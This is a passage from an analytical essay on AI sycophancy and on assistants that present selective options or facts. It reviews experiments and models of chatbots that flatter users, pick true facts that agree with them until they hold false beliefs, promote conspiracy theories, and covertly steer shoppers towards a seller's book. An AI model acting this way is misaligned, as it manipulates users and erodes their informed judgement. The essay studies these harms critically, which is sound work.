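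The results for the more sycophantic chatbot show why confidence is a poor guide: an assistant can evidently make people surer of themselves without telling them anything more useful. In tasks without a correct answer, it raised people's certainty by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In tasks with a correct answer, it raised certainty about as much as the baseline did but improved accuracy no more, and possibly less. It also made people on opposite sides more confident that the right choice lay on their own side, although their choices hadn't moved apart.

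### Compared with deciding alone

Defenders of the broadening view can reply that critics compare the assistant with an ideal adviser who mentions every option, when most people would otherwise decide alone or ask a friend who also overlooks some. The woman might never have thought of renegotiating on her own. If the assistant doesn't mention it either, she is no worse off for asking, and she may have learned something useful about salaries. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chat, which allows this comparison. Many experiments on sycophancy lack such a group.

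The reply is partly convincing, and it applies to arguments as well as options. The baseline chatbot's arguments were lopsided, but more than a third went against the person's leaning. If people deciding alone think of even fewer arguments against their own leaning, a lopsided set can still broaden their thinking. Many real decisions also resemble the experiment's scales, such as how much to save or how many extra shifts to take.

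But the reply doesn't cover options that the woman already had in mind, such as declining. If seeing three ways of accepting makes her stop considering that option, she has lost something she would have kept by thinking alone. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask people what they are considering before and after a conversation, and let them answer in their own words. Conlon and Schwardmann also acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on choices that involve people's identity or self-image. Career decisions are more likely to involve these than guesses about a company's earnings.

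### Do users want more flattery?

Assistants that mostly help today could still get worse if users rewarded flattery and companies supplied more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for demand for flattery and didn't find it. After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales and said whether they would like the same chatbot again, knowing that their answer might count. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference was marginally significant.

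These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that people always want more flattery. Participants weren't more likely to ask for AI help on tasks where it pushed people apart, and those who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than the others. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current models may already give about as much validation as people like. They don't claim that people dislike sycophancy, because they didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline.

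In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and disagree where appropriate, the ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version about 0.8 points below the ordinary one for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly differently from the ordinary one.

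The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of test questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for a neutral model. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Raters didn't see those tests, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant. And because the objective version was told to point out flaws and disagree, they may have disliked its manner more than its independence. Naveed and Fain say that their design can't separate the two.

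*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people like sycophancy. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots and chose one to continue with. One chatbot affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and presented several perspectives, and one challenged them. About 55% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 33% under an even split. They were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Participants in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' study of interpersonal advice also preferred the more agreeable model (Stanford, 2026).

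The experiments disagree mostly because they compared different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with a stronger form. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with neutrality and with challenge. Naveed and Fain covered nearly the whole range and found that ratings rose from the objective version to the ordinary one, then levelled off. With only about 50 people talking to each version, they could easily have missed a decline as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found.

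The tasks also differed. Someone deciding how to invest $1,000 or estimating a tax bill has a reason to prefer useful information, while someone describing a personal problem may mainly want to feel understood. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* summarises an experiment on political attitudes in which Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme.

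People may object to obvious flattery but welcome quiet agreement. In an experiment with 224 people, reported in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found that a chatbot gained trust by adapting its stance to the user when its tone was neutral, but lost trust when it also paid compliments. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra instruction increased both agreement and flattery, so the slight fall in demand may have been a reaction to the flattery alone.

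These results suggest that users aren't asking for much more sycophancy than they already get, but also give companies little reason to offer less. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral chatbot that most people passed over had been told to present several perspectives. In another of their experiments, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot and people who talked to a neutral one gave similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. If users can't tell which assistant showed them more, they won't choose it for that reason. None of these studies had people choose between an assistant that listed three ways of accepting a job and one that also mentioned turning it down.

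## The case that every adviser sets a menu

An assistant that mentioned turning the job down would still leave out other options, such as asking to work part-time, and a careers adviser or a friend would too. So on the third view of AI assistants, the job-offer reply can't be wrong just because it leaves options out. Anyone who objects to the reply has to explain what separates a fair selection from a manipulative one.

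### The cafeteria director

The argument comes from work on public policy that long predates chatbots. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people choose. She could use the order she thinks best for her customers, choose one at random, or try to make everyone as obese as possible. But the food has to go in some order, so she can't avoid influencing people.

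Thaler and Sunstein's real-world example is the American workplace pension. Some employers wait for staff to sign up, while others enrol them automatically and let them leave. In one study they cite, automatic enrolment raised initial membership from 49% to 86%. Requiring everyone to choose isn't neutral either. It produces more members than waiting for people to sign up and fewer than automatic enrolment, and it forces a decision on people who would rather not make one. They argue that when such influence seems absent, it is usually because the starting point looks so natural that nobody notices it. Similarly, a list of three ways to accept a job looks natural to someone already leaning towards accepting it, so they may not notice its influence.

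The comparison with a cafeteria is limited because the cafeteria still offers every dish. Thaler and Sunstein would even let the director move the desserts to another part of the room, provided they aren't hard to find. The woman with the job offer is also free to do anything she could do before, but if she has never thought of renegotiating her present job, she doesn't know that option exists. An assistant does have to select, but it doesn't follow that it may keep quiet about having done so.

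Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, doubts that this kind of influence is inevitable. He points out that researchers have to work hard to find reliable framing effects, that some of these effects shrink with experience, and that for many choices a range of equivalent wordings would give much the same result. He also objects to applying the term "choice architecture" to things nobody designed. Sunstein has used it for a sunny day and a romantic moon, and Koralus replies that one could as well call the Amazon rainforest garden architecture. These are good objections to the claim that every wording steers people, but they matter less for a list of options, because a short reply has to leave some out however it is worded.

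### Four tests for a fair selection

One test is whether the woman would endorse the selection if she also saw everything it left out. If she had already ruled out staying, she might say that the three ways of accepting were what she needed, but if renegotiating had never occurred to her, she would probably be annoyed. Thaler and Sunstein suggest practical substitutes for asking each person, such as choosing the arrangement that most people would pick if asked outright, or the one that the fewest people opt out of. They admit that the first can be circular, since what people pick may depend on where they started. Counting opt-outs works badly for assistants, because users who don't know that a list is partial have no reason to complain about it, and an assistant could score well even if it left out options they would have wanted.

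Another test is whether the selection serves the user's ends. Thaler and Sunstein want to help people towards the choices they would make with complete information, unlimited mental abilities and perfect willpower. The reply passes this test if the new job is better for the woman, even though she never compared it with staying, and fails if staying is better. An assistant that deliberately hid the option to decline for her own good would also pass, though many people would consider that a clear case of manipulation.

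Sunstein later proposed a test based on the method of influence, calling an action manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The job-offer reply gives the woman plenty to reflect on, but only about the terms on which she might accept. The reply passes the test if she was asking how to accept and fails if she was asking whether to accept, and the word "sufficiently" doesn't determine which question counts.

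The last question is whether she can contest the selection. Loosely speaking she can, because she can write back, but on a stricter reading she also has to know that the list is partial and roughly how the assistant chose it. Otherwise she has nothing to object to. The reply doesn't meet this stricter standard, but adding one sentence would mostly fix it: "I've assumed you want to accept, but we could also look at declining, renegotiating your current job or asking for more time."

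### Hidden influence and indifferent influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, which seems to fit the job-offer reply well. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk thinks this definition is wrong because some manipulation is obvious. He borrows the example of a father who thinks New York is dangerous and keeps telling his daughter how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes, until she cancels her trip out of guilt. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines a case where the pressure, whether or not it counts as manipulation, is also open. A health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

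Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how the target reacts. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. On the hidden-influence view, no manipulation took place, even though the salesman acted the same way he would have with a more trusting customer. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to the victims and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. An AI company could similarly shift responsibility to users by announcing that assistants sometimes omit options, then treating anyone who misses one as having been warned.

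On Klenk's definition, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons she has for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this indifference, because his earlier term, "carelessness", suggested that manipulators were lazy. He also broadens the definition from intended influence to influence that has a function. A video recommender whose function is to keep people watching can therefore be manipulative, whatever its designers intended.

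Klenk's view can give a different result from Sunstein's test. Klenk discusses a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. The voters do reason, but she would switch to any method that worked better, so he counts her as manipulative. A neat table of advantages and drawbacks could be similar. It engages the woman's reasoning, but the assistant may produce it because people who rated replies during training liked neat tables that matched their views.

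To apply the definition, Klenk suggests comparing the method actually used with the one somebody would choose to reveal reasons. A three-option reply meant to show the woman her reasons would probably cover accepting, declining and asking for more time. The actual reply is very different, which is some evidence of indifference, though a conscientious adviser could also have misjudged what she wanted.

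Human approval shapes much of what assistants write, so many of their replies, including excellent ones, might count as manipulative under this definition. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding such an overly broad category is still a challenge. Two identical replies could also get different verdicts because of how developers trained the models, which users can't check. These problems are less serious because Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly, and he counts paternalist choice architects as manipulators too. So the job-offer reply could be manipulative in his sense and still be acceptable.

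| Test | Verdict on the job-offer reply | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| She would endorse the selection | Probably fails | Whether she had already ruled out the missing options |
| It serves her ends | Passes if accepting is best for her | How good her alternatives are |
| It engages her reasoning | Passes on the terms, fails on whether to accept | Which question she was asking |
| She can contest it | Passes on a loose reading, fails on a strict one | Whether she has to know that the list is partial |
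| The influence isn't hidden | Probably fails | How easily she could have noticed |
| It isn't indifferent to her reasons (Klenk) | Fails if approval explains the list | How training shaped the reply |

The strict version of contestability looks the most useful for everyday advice, because anyone can check whether a reply discloses its limits without knowing what is best for the woman or why the model wrote what it did. But she may read the disclosure and ignore it.

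### Asking instead of nudging

An assistant could also list too many options, such as thirty career moves. In the dilemma Koralus describes, people who face too many complicated choices lose agency, the ability to act effectively. If they let a system sort those choices, they may lose autonomy, because the priorities that decide where they end up are no longer their own. He calls the extreme case of this "autocomplete for life".

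Koralus thinks nudges from personalised AI are harder to correct than those in a cafeteria, where everyone sees the same counter and can complain about it together. If each person gets a different nudge, he argues, they have no shared experience to object to, and a general warning that an assistant "may contain nudges" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. He is mainly discussing systems under central control, but the point also applies to ordinary assistants. Two people with the same job offer and opposite leanings could get different lists of options, and neither would see the other's.

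Koralus proposes that assistants work more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student knows the main views and questions in an area and helps them work through these without trying to win them over. The goal is a judgement the student would keep no matter which questions came up, within an appropriate range. Koralus calls this erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "relating to questions").

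Koralus illustrates this with a food-delivery app. A customer in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would have made the same choice after more thought. If a large banner advertises what is popular today, the customer may worry about missing out and order something else, which they would probably reconsider if they thought about it more, even though every restaurant is still available. In the job-offer case, an assistant following Koralus might ask the woman what would make her want to stay.

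One objection is that questions also frame choices. "What salary would make you happy to move?" assumes that the person is moving. Koralus accepts that manipulative rhetoric can take the form of a question. He replies that what matters is whether the questioner is trying to help the other person reach a judgement that holds up under further questions, regardless of the grammar. A tutor's opinions influence which questions come up, but the student can still answer them differently and end up disagreeing with the tutor.

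This is a reasonable reply, but the adviser now selects questions instead of options. Koralus admits that nobody can finally settle which questions are appropriate. He would leave that to communities of people who seek the truth about a subject, and let users decide which communities' questions their assistants draw on. How well open questions work also depends on what the user already knows. "What else could you do?" might remind the woman that she can decline, but it probably won't lead her to an option she has never heard of. The tutor avoids this problem by also teaching the main views, so in practice the proposal needs a good list as well as good questions.

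Koralus sketches the features such an assistant would need but doesn't test one. The closest evidence so far comes from the reflective chatbot in BIT's trial, and it is discouraging. Experiments can measure how far an assistant's questions steer people.

### Choices that are hard to undo

Being able to contest a list helps the woman much less after she has resigned. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions, which change the person who makes them, are often irreversible and leave a lingering sense of the life not chosen. Opting means facing such a decision and making it one's own. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts this with converting and drifting. A person converts when some force overtakes her agency and gives her new values, and drifts when she commits herself through small steps without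 realising it. Ji uses "the illusion of opting" for cases where a person seems to be making a meaningful choice of this kind with an AI system's help but is really converting or drifting.

Ji argues that the illusion can arise even when there are plenty of options, so a longer list wouldn't necessarily remove it. In one example, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while the same technology is changing the entry-level jobs that the degree leads to. In a more ordinary case, the woman could settle on a salary, then a start date, then let the assistant draft an email, without ever deciding whether to leave.

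This is a problem especially for the endorsement test. If a decision changes what a person values, her later approval is partly a result of the decision, so it can't fully show that the advice behind it was good. Ji therefore wants alternatives to stay visible until the person makes an irreversible commitment, and wants companies and institutions to record the assumptions behind a recommendation and offer second chances when a path fails. Ji considers this most urgent for people with few trusted advisers and little room for error, who may rely mainly on one recommendation where others would compare several.

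The argument rests on philosophy and examples, and Ji doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs. Changing jobs is usually less drastic than the decisions Ullmann-Margalit had in mind. Still, the argument gives a good reason for assistants to tell users more about what they have left out when a choice is harder to reverse.

### What developers and the law require

Developers have written versions of several of these tests into the rules for their own models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, forbid an assistant from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, and they count selective emphasis and omitted viewpoints as possible forms of steering. This rule is closest to the test of whose ends the selection serves. It fits the job-offer reply poorly, because the assistant was following the woman's leaning rather than an agenda of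 its own.

OpenAI also forbids misleading people by omission, but that rule covers information the assistant withholds deliberately. Unintended omissions are more likely to breach the instruction to volunteer relevant information. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy can also be broken unintentionally, but it mostly concerns changing an answer to agree with the user rather than which options to list.

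Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar gap between its prohibitions and its broader aims. It prohibits Claude from intentionally creating false impressions, including through true statements and selective framing. It also prohibits influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency, which resembles Sunstein's test. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This is close to the endorsement test, but it can only catch omissions that Claude has noticed. Unintended omissions are better covered by Anthropic's instruction to share relevant information by default. Both companies' documents describe how models should behave and are not evidence of how they actually behave.

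Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The provision combines something like Sunstein's test with a test of whether the person would have decided differently without the technique.

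It covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and a recital explains that the provider needn't have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" makes it difficult to apply to an omission that emerged from training. Even if a court accepted that the job-offer reply was deceptive, someone would have to show that the woman would otherwise have chosen differently, and that taking the job was likely to do her significant harm.

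## Can true but selected information mislead?

Suppose the woman with the job offer asks an assistant whether the new company is a good place to work, and it gives her three true, favourable facts. How much she learns depends on how the assistant picked them, which she can't tell from reading the reply. If it picked three facts at random and all were favourable, they would be decent evidence that the company is good. But if it looked for favourable facts because she sounded keen, she learns very little, because it could have found three at almost any company.

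In February 2026, two research groups published mathematical models of this problem. In both models, the user follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. She multiplies the odds of a belief by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. She doesn't engage in wishful thinking, so any error comes from how the assistant chose the evidence and from her not knowing how it was chosen.

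### Examples drawn from the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who guesses how something works, tells a chatbot her guess and gets a new example. An impartial chatbot ignores her guess and draws the example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws it as if her guess were right. In both cases, she treats the example as independent evidence.

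In a small example with made-up probabilities, a user is trying to find the rule behind some sets of three numbers. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any three even numbers", and one in ten sets of three even numbers rises by two. If she guesses "rising by two", the sycophantic chatbot shows her a set like 8-10-12. That set is ten times as likely under her guess as under the alternative, so her confidence rises from 50% to 91%. A second example like this raises it to 99%. If the real rule is "any three even numbers", she is now almost certain of something false, even though every example she saw fits the real rule.

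She could equally have guessed "any three even numbers". The chatbot would then have drawn from all sets of even numbers, and the example would have ruled out "rising by two" nine times in ten. Her average confidence in "rising by two" would have been 9%. The two guesses were equally likely, so the overall average is halfway between 91% and 9%, which is 50%, where she started. An impartial chatbot would have brought the average down to 9% whatever she guessed.

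Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h, which is also the chance that she names it. The chatbot draws an example d from the hypothesis she names, so the chance of seeing d is p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h), summed over all the hypotheses. This is also how likely she herself thought d was. Her average belief in h after the reply is therefore

Σ p(d) × [p(d|h)p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

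where the sum is now over all possible examples. The p(d) terms cancel, and her average belief is the same as before. A large group of such users would be no more likely to name the right rule after the chat than before it. But each person who keeps repeating a guess keeps getting examples drawn from it, and so becomes surer of it. With an impartial chatbot, the first p(d) is the real frequency of the example in the world. The terms no longer cancel, and with enough examples she settles on the true hypothesis, provided it was among the ones she considered.

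### A number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online. They adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which people learn that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and try to work it out. Wason's participants mostly tested sets of numbers that fitted their own guess. In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. Participants guessed the rule after seeing 2-4-6 and after each of two further sets, and each time rated how likely they were to be right.

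The researchers assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

| Version | How it chose new sets of numbers | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess but fit the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about the numbers, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
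| Confirming | To fit both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random examples. Most people in the random group still hadn't found the rule, so they had good reason to be less confident.

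The firmest finding about discovery is the gap of almost 24 points between the default chatbot and random examples (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 34 points). The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot suppressed discovery about as much as the confirming one, but their test would have counted the two as equivalent even if their discovery rates had differed by almost 12 points, twice the default chatbot's rate.

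The random group also had more dropouts, with about 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. Even if a similar share of the random group had dropped out before giving a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

Random examples worked better than ones chosen to prove people wrong, probably because the chosen ones left similar guesses open. A set such as 2-8-14 breaks the guess "rises by two" but still rises, so a participant can switch to "rising even numbers". A random set such as 14-2-8 would rule out that guess too. Contradicting a user's stated view therefore doesn't necessarily show her the full range of possibilities.

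Telling the assistant to be enthusiastic didn't make matters worse than the default, though the difference between the two versions is small enough to be chance. This fits the earlier point that an assistant's tone is separate from what it leaves out.

The task does favour the theory, because the true rule is broader than most first guesses, and an example that fits both can never show that the guess is too narrow. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which has language models play similar games, points out that trying to disprove a guess is the single best strategy only when the guess lies wholly inside the true rule. If the two only partly overlap, a player can also discover that her guess is wrong by testing examples that fit it. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and nobody had a strong opinion about the numbers beforehand.

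### A sycophant that never lies

The second model deals more directly with selected truths. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with a chatbot. Their simulated user is deciding which of two answers is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous.

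In each round, the user first voices one of the answers, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The bot then privately receives two new facts. An impartial bot mentions one at random. A sycophantic bot says whatever will most increase her confidence in the answer she just voiced, and makes something up if it has to. Finally, she updates her belief as if the bot were impartial.

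The "factual sycophant" is a sycophantic bot that can't make anything up. It has to report one of two true facts, and it picks one that agrees with what the user said last. If both contradict her, it still reports one of them. It has no goal of convincing her of either answer.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from never to always. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic and free to make things up. The factual sycophant deluded fewer users, but the share still rose with the sycophancy rate, and it was already significantly higher than with an impartial bot when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

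### Working through the numbers

In these simulations, each fact favours the truth with probability 0.6. An impartial bot therefore reports a fact favouring the false view 40% of the time, whatever the user says.

Suppose she has just stated the false view. The factual sycophant can support it unless both facts favour the truth, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. So it reports a fact favouring the false view 64% of the time.

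A fact favouring the false view has a probability of 0.6 if that view is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. The user doesn't know that the bot is selecting facts, so each one of this kind leads her to multiply the odds of the false view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A fact favouring the truth leads her to divide the odds by 1.5. If she starts undecided, ten typical rounds with an impartial bot give her four facts for the false view and six against, which lowers her confidence in it to about 31%. If she voices the false view in all ten rounds with the factual sycophant, the expected split is 6.4 for and 3.6 against, which raises her confidence to about 76% even though every fact is true.

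In the simulation, the user sometimes voices the true view. The factual sycophant then supports the false view only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user voices each view half the time, so she hears a fact for the false view 40% of the time, the same as with an impartial bot. The sycophant therefore doesn't favour either side at the start, but it amplifies any chance imbalance in the early facts. If her confidence in the false view is q, the chance that the next fact supports it is 0.16 + 0.48q.

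| Her confidence in the false view | Chance that the next fact supports it | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | Towards the truth |
| 71% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 59% | Towards the false view |
| 99% | 64% | Towards the false view |

The user passes the turning point of 71% confidence in the false view once she has heard three more facts for it than for the truth. She needs a lead of twelve facts to become 99% sure. By the same arithmetic, an impartial bot would eventually make fewer than 1% of users that sure of the false view, while a bot that is always a factual sycophant would do so for about 15%. Both percentages would be slightly lower after 100 rounds.

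The turning point depends on how often the bot is sycophantic. At a rate of 70%, the user has to be 80% sure of the false view before her belief starts, on average, to move away from the truth. At 50%, she has to be 92% sure, and below about 42% this reversal never happens. Sycophancy still does some harm at these lower rates, because a user who has been unlucky early on recovers more slowly.

So it matters how sycophantic real assistants are. Chandra and colleagues take a rough range of 50–70% from Fanous and colleagues' study of medical and mathematical questions. But Batista and Griffiths, citing the same study, report that models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The calculation depends on how often an assistant chooses among true facts to suit the user, and neither figure measures that.

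### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She has to work that out from the conversation while trying to answer her original question.

If she knew that the bot was always a factual sycophant, she could correct for it completely. After voicing the false view, she would expect the bot to support it most of the time, so a supporting fact should multiply her odds on that view by only about 1.3. A fact against it would mean that both facts favoured the truth, so she should divide the odds by 2.25. On average she would then move towards the truth faster than with an impartial bot, because she learns about two facts whenever the bot disagrees with her.

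Without knowing the sycophancy rate, she did much better than the naive user but still went wrong slightly more often than with an impartial bot. When the bot could invent facts, this happened at sycophancy rates of 10–50%. At higher rates, she noticed that it kept agreeing and stopped trusting it. The factual sycophant misled her more often than the inventing bot did, and its effect kept growing with the sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot only selects true facts. The arithmetic supports this, because an undecided user would hear agreement from the factual sycophant about 74% of the time, compared with 50% from an impartial bot and 100% from one that always invents facts when it needs them to agree.

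These effects are small, however. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds*, the charts for informed users only go up to 1.5%, while those for naive users go up to 60%. Some error is also unavoidable, since even a perfect reasoner who is 99% sure will sometimes be wrong. Within the model, warning users protects them a great deal, though not completely.

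The warning has a drawback when the bot often invents facts. The informed user learns to ignore the bot and her belief stays close to 50%, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't find out the truth.

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with a second person who trusts the user and talks to her afterwards. At a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users became deluded and almost no informed ones did, yet informed users passed on 85–95% as much distortion as naive users. That figure is less alarming than it seems, because Konigsberg measures distortion relative to a user who had talked to an impartial bot and so had probably learned the truth. An informed user who is merely undecided, and has nothing useful to pass on, also counts as spreading distortion.

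### Real people and mostly true claims

Testing whether selected truths mislead people requires real participants, not simulated users. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When it argued for the theory without restrictions, belief rose by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a further experiment with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points.

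Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

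This matches the simulations, where sticking to the truth reduced the problem but didn't solve it. However, an automated fact-check rated about 6% of the restricted model's claims for the theories as clearly false, so this isn't a clean test of true statements. The model was also instructed to persuade, whereas a sycophantic assistant follows whatever the user seems to believe.

Some evidence supports the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues assume, in which the user's words shape the bot's replies and the replies shape what the user says next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people who had developed delusions. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. But these conversations had already gone badly wrong, so they can't show how strong the loop is in an ordinary request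 for advice.

### Other sources and familiar arguments

The simulated user gets information only from the bot. Facts from friends or websites that didn't select them to please her would pull her back towards the truth. With the numbers from the worked example, a user who keeps voicing the false view would need about 14 impartial facts from elsewhere to cancel out every ten from the factual sycophant. That is a lot for someone who mostly asks the assistant, but not for someone who reads widely about a big decision.

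The model also gives every fact the same weight, however familiar it is. Real users may give more weight to arguments that are new to them, which could be one reason why chats made choices more similar in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

In Chandra and colleagues' work, the user also has both possible answers in mind from the start. That is roughly true of a question like "Is this company a good place to work?" but not of an open-ended one like "What should I do about this offer?"

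### Missing facts and missing options

The models apply fairly directly when an assistant leaves out facts about an option the woman already has in mind, such as declining. If the assistant keeps choosing true facts that favour accepting, she may become surer about accepting than the full evidence justifies. She can partly protect herself by treating its agreement as weak evidence and any objection it raises as strong evidence.

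That defence doesn't work for an option she has never thought of. Bayes' rule divides her confidence only among the possibilities on her list. If renegotiating her present job has never occurred to her, she can distrust every favourable fact about the new company and still not think of renegotiating. In this respect, a missing option could be harder to correct for than a missing fact.

But the models don't show that leaving out an option does harm. An error in these models means confidence in something false, and there may be no true answer to which job would suit her best. She might have accepted the offer even if she had seen the other options. The models also can't be used to estimate how often assistants leave out options that people would have wanted, because the researchers chose the sycophancy rates themselves.

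The number game is closer to the problem of missing options. Some participants had probably not considered "any three even numbers" until an unexpected example ruled out their first guess. This suggests that an assistant could help by choosing some options without regard to what the user favours, as well as by arguing against the option she prefers. Batista and Griffiths could easily prepare random examples because they knew the rule, but for a career decision someone would first have to collect the reasonable options.

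## Do assistants leave out options users would have wanted?

Most of the direct evidence on the options assistants present concerns books and T-shirts rather than careers, because shops have a list of everything they sell. Researchers can compare that list with what an assistant showed a customer.

An assistant can give someone a short or lopsided list of options for at least three reasons. A sponsor may want it to sell something, it may adapt to what the user seems to favour, or models may produce much the same ideas for everyone who asks. Only the second of these is sycophancy, and pushing a sponsor's product on a reluctant customer is nearly the opposite.

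The woman might have been given three ways of accepting the job because a recruitment company had paid for the assistant, because the assistant had followed her leaning, or because models might tell everyone with a good offer to accept and negotiate. The reply she received would look the same in each case. If a man with the same offer leaned towards declining, an assistant that adapts to its users would give him three ways of declining, while one that was sponsored or gave everyone the same advice would still give him three ways of accepting.

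### Steering between books

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 528 people in Britain talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The researchers told the assistant which novel to favour and told it not to lie. The assistant mentioned that novel about 1.7 times as often as the other. About 36% of people would have picked the other book if the assistant had favoured it instead. About 39% didn't realise that the assistant was steering them, although the instructions had told everyone that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

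In one conversation, a reader said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant conceded that this pointed towards *Kafka on the Shore*, then praised the reader's adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a change. The flattery served the seller and worked against the reader's stated taste. Both novels stayed on offer throughout, so the experiment shows that an assistant can steer users between options, but not that it leaves options out. The purchase was also hypothetical, and someone with no strong view about two similar novels has little reason to resist a recommendation.

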